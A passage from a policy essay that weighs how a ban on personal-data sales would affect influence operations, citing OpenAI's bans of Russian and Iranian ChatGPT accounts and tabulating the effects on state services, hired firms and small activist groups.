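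The account bans are more useful for what the companies learn. The October group used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see it produce campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Those reports discussed wages, hiring and firing, which helped OpenAI conclude that the group controlled the think tank. Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that they also provided information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. A ban on data sales would not have produced that information.

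In a 2024 comparison of ten measures against disinformation for the Carnegie Endowment, Bateman and Jackson rated the effectiveness of removing fake networks as "modest" and that of reducing data collection and targeted ads as "limited", and judged the data measures harder to carry out on a large scale. The ranking is plausible for mass persuasion, but the evidence behind it is thin. They found very little research on how privacy rules affect disinformation, and relied partly on a study that linked Europe's GDPR to a 12% fall in page views and online sales revenue but did not examine politics. The ratings also don't cover blackmail or surveillance, where the case for restricting data is strongest.

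### Whom a sales ban would constrain

The table below applies this evidence to three kinds of operator: the intelligence service of a large state, a commercial firm that runs campaigns for governments (as OpenAI suspected in the Iranian case), and a group of a dozen activists with $20,000. A narrow community could be the churchgoers of one city or the emigrants from one country.

The ratings are judgments that assume a stronger ban than any in force. This hypothetical ban would cover contact details, inferred traits and phone locations, and would forbid sales to all three operators. The ratings also assume that brokers would obey it whenever they knew who was buying. The American bans would have less effect because they exempt lists of contact details and allow sales to most firms outside the six named countries.

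| Operator | Mass persuasion | Pressure on named people | Reaching a narrow community |
|---|---|---|---|
| State intelligence service | Hardly. It has stolen files, surveys and front media, and the bought file adds little to a good untailored message. | Moderately. It can hack or follow people instead, but this takes longer and may expose its agents. | A little. It can buy through a front company and spread the cost over many records. |
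| Hired firm | A little. It loses a selling point with clients, but platforms can still find broad audiences for it. | A lot. It usually has no wiretaps or informers, so it would have to commit crimes or pay a surveillance company. | Moderately. Platforms' own categories are cruder than a list of phones seen at a church, and a middleman's fee could cancel the saving. |
| Small group | Hardly. At $100 per person persuaded, its budget would change about 200 minds without data, and buying records would rarely improve on that. | A lot if the target posts little. Hardly if the target's own posts reveal a home or workplace. | Moderately. It could have bought 5,000 names for about $600. It can find active members free in online groups, but not the quiet ones. |
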